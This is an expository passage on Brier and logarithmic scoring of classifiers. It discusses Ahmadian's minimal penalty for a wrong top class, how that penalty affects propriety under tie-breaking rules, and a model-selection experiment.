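Developers of classifiers, which assign each case to one of several classes, complain instead that a proper score can favor a forecast whose top class is wrong over one whose top class is right. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 34, 33 and 33 percent and the first class is correct, its top class is right and its Brier score, summed over the classes, is 0.653. If another gives 51, 49 and 0 percent and the second class is correct, its top class is wrong, but its score is 0.520, which is better. The logarithmic score ranks them the same way, at 1.08 for the first and 0.71 for the second.

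Ahmadian and co-workers objected to this in 2025 and proposed an extra penalty whenever the top class is wrong, large enough that every right answer scores better than every wrong one. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, works out how large it has to be. With c classes, the worst Brier score for a right answer is 1 − 1/c, which occurs when the probabilities are all equal. The best score for a wrong answer is close to 1/2, when two classes are nearly tied. The penalty must exceed the difference,

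1/2 − 1/c.

This is 1/6 for three classes, a quarter of the penalty proposed in 2025. It is zero for two classes, because the problem can't arise there.

The first reply is that the original ranking is reasonable, because the second classifier gave 49 percent to the class that occurred and the first gave it only 34 percent. If the true chances were 51, 49 and 0 percent, the second forecast would be ideal, and its top class would still be wrong 49 percent of the time. A probability forecast covers all the classes, not just the top one, and a proper score is meant to favor the true probabilities on average over many cases.

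The second reply is that a score can stay proper with the extra penalty. A fixed penalty for a wrong top class is a multiple of the zero-one score, and the sum of a strictly proper score and a proper one is strictly proper. But this can fail if a tie counts as right whenever the correct class is among those tied, as it does in the software released with the 2025 proposal. Someone who believes 51, 49 and 0 percent could then report 50, 50 and 0, which raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0002 and avoids a penalty that an honest forecaster would incur 49 percent of the time. Ahmadian proves that the penalized scores are strictly proper if a fixed rule always credits just one of the tied classes.

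The penalty is therefore another choice of weights, and it suits someone who acts only on the top class. As it grows, the score becomes more like a count of errors and depends less on calibration. Ahmadian tested whether larger penalties help developers choose which version of a model to keep during training. With ten classes, the chosen models classified slightly better on average as the penalty grew, but this could have been chance, and it did not happen with 47 classes. The experiment also could not isolate the effect of ranking every right answer above every wrong one, because the comparison score turned out to do this too, though it was not meant to.
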